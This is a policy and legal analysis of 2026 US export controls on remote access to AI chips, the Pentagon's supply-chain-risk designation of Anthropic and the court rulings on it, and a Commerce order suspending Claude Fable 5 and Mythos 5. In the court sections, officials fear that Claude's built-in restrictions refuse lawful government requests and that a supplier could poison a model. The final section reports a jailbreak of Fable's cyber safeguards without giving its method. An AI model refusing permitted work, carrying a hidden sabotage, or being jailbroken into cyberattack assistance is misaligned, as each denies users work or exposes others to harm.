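The gap goes back to January 2009. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that month that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A customer who rents a server receives only the results of a calculation. The opinion hardly mattered for AI while Chinese companies could buy the same processors. After BIS restricted those sales in October 2022, the opinion meant that the agency controlled where a chip went but not who used it.

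The October 2023 controls on what Chinese companies could buy abroad also covered their subsidiaries, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company could rent H200s freely but needed a licence to buy them.

The AI Diffusion Rule blurred this distinction. In January 2025 BIS moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as its new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could argue that the restriction on subsidiaries no longer applied either. On that reading, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and own the chips itself.

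BIS let the confusion last a year before rejecting that reading in guidance dated 31 May 2026. It explained that the requirement for subsidiaries was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied, and that its promise not to enforce covered only sales with no company from Macau or a D:5 country behind them. It also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

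The guidance covered ownership but not renting. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access, but the Senate had not. On 12 November The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was finishing its own rule. The rule could help the department answer its critics, much of whose criticism concerned a single company.

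### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls.

Reports of the sums involved differ widely. The New York Times wrote in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and that the Commerce Department was investigating it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of which may have involved chips that ended up in China. A headline in The Information puts Nvidia chip sales to China at "$7 Billion-Plus". These figures do not necessarily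 conflict, because the first two cover what Megaspeed bought or agreed to buy, while the third seems to cover only chips that served Chinese customers.

In November 2026 the Singapore government confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that left Singapore for Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory. Neither government said the chips had reached China.

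Whether Megaspeed broke the rules, and how, depends on facts that investigators have not published. Renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer was legal at the time. Shipping the same chips to China without a licence would have been a violation, as would selling them to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Much of the public debate treats all three as smuggling.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The board brought him back on 23 November. Nvidia said the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national-security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia is also recruiting its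 first chief compliance officer.

Jensen Huang then said in a statement to Congress that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive data, and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He also expressed his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*).

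The House committees that interviewed Huang in private on 1 December were not satisfied. By their count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs one of the committees, accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. The phrase matters legally because "knowledge" of a violation under the EAR includes awareness that one is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. Avoiding questions about where its chips go therefore does not protect a seller, though Mast's charge is still only an accusation.

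At a Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, criticized both Huang and the administration, asking how he had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How many chips reached China

The largest recent estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, that is enough power for about a million H200s, more than the 879,000 that Washington licensed for sale in China.

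Part of their evidence is public. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The gap shows that a large trade passes through other countries, but many of these servers are ordinary machines that anyone may export.

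Prices help separate the two kinds. The trade figures for Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. In late 2025, a server with eight H200s sold in China for about $300,000. The average therefore suggests that many of the machines contain top-end AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

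The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to check because it relies partly on private sources. It also relies on comparing the number of chips that factories ship with the number that SemiAnalysis can find in data centres outside China, and some of the missing chips may be in data centres that the firm has not found. Even so, the trade data make it hard to believe that smuggling is minor.

### What the November rule controls

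BIS published its interim final rule for inspection on 16 November and put it into force three days later without first asking for public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. BIS says the rule targets "Super Intelligence" chips, using the term that an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

BIS controls the supply of chips according to what a data centre will do with them, but the rule does not turn renting itself into an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips concerned. BIS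 reviews applications case by case.

Several provisions are meant to stop operators getting round the threshold. BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent a significant number to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. A server maker cannot avoid the controls by building American chips into a foreign machine, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for goods with little American content.

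BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, because it considers them a lesser threat. The exemption matters greatly to Chinese shopping and video companies, which run such systems abroad and also train AI models.

Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the final user is. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to approve a licence. Washington has some reason to trust its own companies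 more, since it can inspect and prosecute them easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in five large markets.

BIS also tightened its rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package the chips. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has an approved status or the foundry can show otherwise, for example by checking the number of transistors. BIS now gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement for AI chips. The rules address a known risk of diversion. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design firm Sophgo after one of Sophgo's chips turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

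Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat suits the limits of American power abroad, since BIS cannot easily remove chips from a building in Johor but can deny the owner the next generation. A shorter grace period covers some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives 21 December as the deadline for completing them.

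Operators may also have to worry about earlier data centres that served Chinese users remotely. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of those data centres. Companies that relied on BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 have a strong argument against those assertions.

### A data centre in Johor

Suppose an operator headquartered in Kuala Lumpur wants to buy 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It has promised 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, which will use them to train a language model. Each H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the Chinese tenant would get a total TPP of about 15.8 million. Because this exceeds 12 million, an exporter that knows of the lease needs a licence. The tenant's Singapore address makes no difference, because its parent is in Beijing.

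The operator could reduce the lease to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP. The control on remote access would no longer apply, but the export would still need a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The result changes if the operator is American:

| Operator's headquarters | 700 H200s for the Chinese tenant | 1,000 H200s for the Chinese tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Licence needed for the destination | Licence needed for the destination and the end use |
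| United States | No licence, but reports required | Licence needed for the end use |

The limit works out at 759 H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s. A cluster of 759 H200s could complete the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s in the formats used for AI. It used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months, but a cluster of that size would now need a licence.

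A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would suit inference, because separate data centres can answer different users. It would help much less with training one large model, which needs fast connections between the chips.

### Treasury, Commerce and Beijing

BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but they do not usually announce that others wrote them.

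The statement came out of an open quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce departments. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear how much of the text the Treasury drafted, since Commerce was reportedly finalising a rule on the same subject four days earlier. But companies can infer from the credit line that BIS no longer decides this policy alone, and that Commerce's support may not be enough.

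In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as "an important step". The timing was awkward for the White House because Trump left for Asia the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

Beijing objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as paraphrased in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This went further than in June, when it responded to an earlier American move against chip "loopholes" only by urging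 Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has some merit, because BIS can now regulate a lease between a Malaysian landlord and a Singaporean tenant under which only data leaves Malaysia. The United States answers that the landlord accepted conditions when it bought a product made with American technology. That argument is weaker for chips that arrived before the conditions existed.

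### What inspectors can check

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia announced that, from 30 November, it would require foreign cloud providers that rent out its data-centre chips to prove where the chips are with its monitoring software.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. An operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The operator can also disconnect the chip, which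 would give inspectors a reason to visit but would not show where the chip went.

Location checks help detect smuggled chips but are almost useless against illegal renting. A chip that has never left Johor passes every location check, even if a laboratory in Beijing uses it all day. To find the real user, the operator has to examine who owns and funds the tenant. It can use company registers to identify a subsidiary that has done little to hide its parent, but a shell company with a local director and a hidden backer is much harder to identify. The operator also has a reason not to look too closely, because it would lose a paying customer if it found such a backer.

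Checking what the chips are used for is even harder. An operator can sometimes tell training from inference by how much power a tenant's chips draw and how they communicate, but it normally cannot read the tenant's code or data. A company could rent chips for an exempt recommender system and switch some of them to training a language model overnight. Unless BIS demands detailed records from operators, the exemption will depend largely on what the tenant says it is doing.

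BIS has few people to do this work. In 2025 its budget for all controlled technologies was about $191 million, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. An officer who visits a data centre can count the servers and compare serial numbers with the export papers, but only with the host country's cooperation, and the visit gives little assurance of where the chips will be a month later. BIS has tried to make host governments do more of the work by threatening import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

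Suppliers and banks have so far enforced the rule faster than inspectors could. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers, reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business presumably had nothing to do with China, since a supplier will often drop a whole region when a licence may take months and a mistake may bring prosecution.

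Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The new licence requirement does not apply, because delivering a chip to Texas is not an export. However, American authorities can inspect a building in Texas far more easily than one in Johor.

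## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US government aimed its chip controls at China, but in early 2026 it used a different national-security power against an American AI developer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

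### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and built Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer.

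Anthropic let these customers do some things it forbids others, including offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It objected to surveillance because lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind, so a promise to stay within the law would not have been enough. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

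The contract limited how the department could use Claude, but Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

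### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the limits.

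Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which both hold military contracts and rent Anthropic much of its computing power.

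On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on the 4th. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion, dates this order to 6 March, while the San Francisco court dates it to the 5th.

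### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The DPA gave the Pentagon less power over Anthropic than Hegseth's threat implied. The act mainly lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, but Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the product. Anthropic could have claimed both exceptions, since its military terms had always contained the two limits and it did not sell the Pentagon a version of Claude without them.

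A second power helps the government more. The president may allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence, and one condition might be that a usage limit does not apply. Presidents have seldom used this power since the Cold War, and no court has decided whether it lets the government rewrite a software licence. The Act also let the president requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

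If the department wanted only to be released from a promise, an order cancelling two clauses would have been enough, because Claude was already running on its partners' servers. But cancelling clauses would not change any refusals that came from Claude's training. To change those, the government would have had to make Anthropic's researchers train a different model, which nothing in the Act clearly allows.

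Rita Lin, the federal judge who heard the San Francisco case, thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the designation. The threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet three days later Hegseth declared the company a danger. The department justified the designation by a fear that Anthropic might sabotage its models, and a government with that fear would be unlikely to force the company to supply them. The two positions would be easier to reconcile if the concern were only that Anthropic was unreliable, because a product can be so useful that depending on an unreliable supplier becomes dangerous.

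### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth invoked the two laws in separate letters signed on the same day, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The 2011 law covers only the Defense Department's national-security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers purchasing across the government.

| | 2011 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
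| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

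Hickey explains that under the 2018 law, a company has 60 days to challenge a designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The 2011 law has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Citing an urgent threat to national security, the department skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires.

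The two courts diverged early. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, calling it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He had a point about the department's own systems, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

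On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

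### The San Francisco ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She started with the government's evidence, which was almost entirely Michael's memo. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector business declared in writing that this was impossible, because a model does not change once the department has installed it and the company cannot access it. The government offered nothing to contradict them and dropped the point.

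It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that. The department tests each new model before using it and decides whether to install it. She concluded that Anthropic differed only in that the department said it no longer trusted the company, largely because of Anthropic's public statements.

That led to Lin's finding under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on Michael's complaint that the company had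 become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the two limits for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic high security clearances.

This part of her reasoning is the most open to dispute. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract and publicly criticized the government, so the timing of the punishment, a day later, does not show which of them provoked it. Michael's memo also gave the contract terms as a reason for the risk before it mentioned the press. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of a wish to punish, because banning Claude from the housing finance regulator does nothing to protect a weapon system.

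Lin also found that the department had misread the 2011 law. Congress wrote it to counter covert attacks by adversaries, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss any. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but it had used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

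The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with Anthropic, but it never withdrew the order.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic had a right to be heard before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. With a warning, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

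Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the department free to stop buying Claude. The decision was still "a major legal victory", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) put it.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law (No. 26-1049). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

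The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that it does, since the statute lists sabotage and malicious code. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority relied on more general words in the definition, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these readings, a company creates a supply-chain risk if it controls how its product works to rule out certain uses, even if its reasons are honest. The majority wrote that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The law's wording gives this interpretation some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

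The majority then found "ample support" for the department's fears. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It left the president and the secretary to weigh such risks.

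On free speech, Katsas and Rao concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for favouring AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Henderson used the same rules of interpretation and reached the opposite result. In her view, Congress passed the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". When a list ends in a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate", courts usually read the phrase in light of the words before it, which here include sabotage and malicious code. A supplier that writes its limits into a contract and defends them openly is not deceiving anyone. The law's history also supported her, since Congress had been worried about hostile suppliers.

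Henderson wrote that under the majority's "sterilized definition," any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the department found unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The department could therefore turn a disagreement about terms into a national-security finding just by calling the terms unreasonable. She addressed only the statute, not free speech.

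The law professor Kevin Frazier agrees with her on the history. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

The two courts applied different definitions, so their rulings on the designation can differ without contradicting each other. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed a set of actions that included the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, both hard to explain as procurement decisions, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's exclusion of one product from its own supply chain.

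Lin and the majority also had different dangers in mind. Lin showed that Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but the majority's concern about built-in restrictions does not depend on remote access. A model can refuse an order because of its training even if nobody at Anthropic knows about the order. There is little evidence, though, that such refusals had hampered the military. The only case of refusals that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude.

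### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that a military cannot plan operations if a supplier keeps a say in how it fights. Even limits that sound as narrow as Anthropic's require someone to decide what they cover. For example, a ship's guns firing on approaching boats without waiting for an officer might count as lethal autonomous warfare, and the navy would not want to settle that question with a software company during an attack. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

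The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters there included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

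Ending the contract would not have fully solved the department's problem, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold the department. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the issue in his memo.

Anthropic's best argument is that the department could more easily have let the agreement end, bought from another supplier and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the change. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department instead relied on a rarely used statute. That choice matters to other suppliers because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. A supplier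 that fears a designation may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, without the department having to use the power.

The government's argument justifies taking Claude out of military systems, including products that other contractors supply. But it does not justify Trump and Hegseth's orders to also stop the Treasury from using Claude for office work, or a parts manufacturer from using it to keep its accounts.

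### Contractors and rivals

Many agencies obeyed Trump's post within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took Claude off its AI platform on the day of the post. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work, though Hegseth's designation did not cover that work. Trade associations told Lin of cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members might have to rebuild products containing work done with Claude.

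OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the department objected less to the principles than to Anthropic's insistence on writing them as its own limits. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that soon leaked.

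The government continued to deal with Anthropic. In April the company announced that it would use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos even though it is part of the Defense Department.

### What the exclusion cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so Anthropic risked losing more from its other customers. The company told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

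That was Anthropic's own forecast of what would happen without the court protection it was seeking. According to Reuters, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of a stock-market listing. Neither court quantified the actual loss.

Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the meantime. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended most of the measures after a month, so the growth did not show what effect they would have had. It does suggest that the 2018 designation, which stayed in force throughout, was not enough on its own to stop the company growing. What happened to the government contracts is also unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled them, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

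### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by mid-November they had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they will probably rehear it, because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would normally vacate the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

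Until then, civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for business unrelated to the military but may not build it into the department's systems. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, where both sides agreed to wait for the ruling in Washington. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit keeps to its view, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

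## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain an export licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. For the first two weeks, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The US government had never before used an export control to take an AI model off the market.

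### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, which was for the general public, had strict filters against requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

By Friday officials wanted Fable withdrawn. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that they spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to persuade the company. A source there told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about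 10 p.m.

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which takes effect on receipt. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to shut out all its customers to comply. On 30 June, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationalities in real time. The users it cut off included the National Security Agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

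A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Nextgov puts the list at around 100 organisations. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Late on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

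### Competing accounts of the reason

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon found the bypass almost by accident while testing the new model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House.

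David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account the day after the order. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

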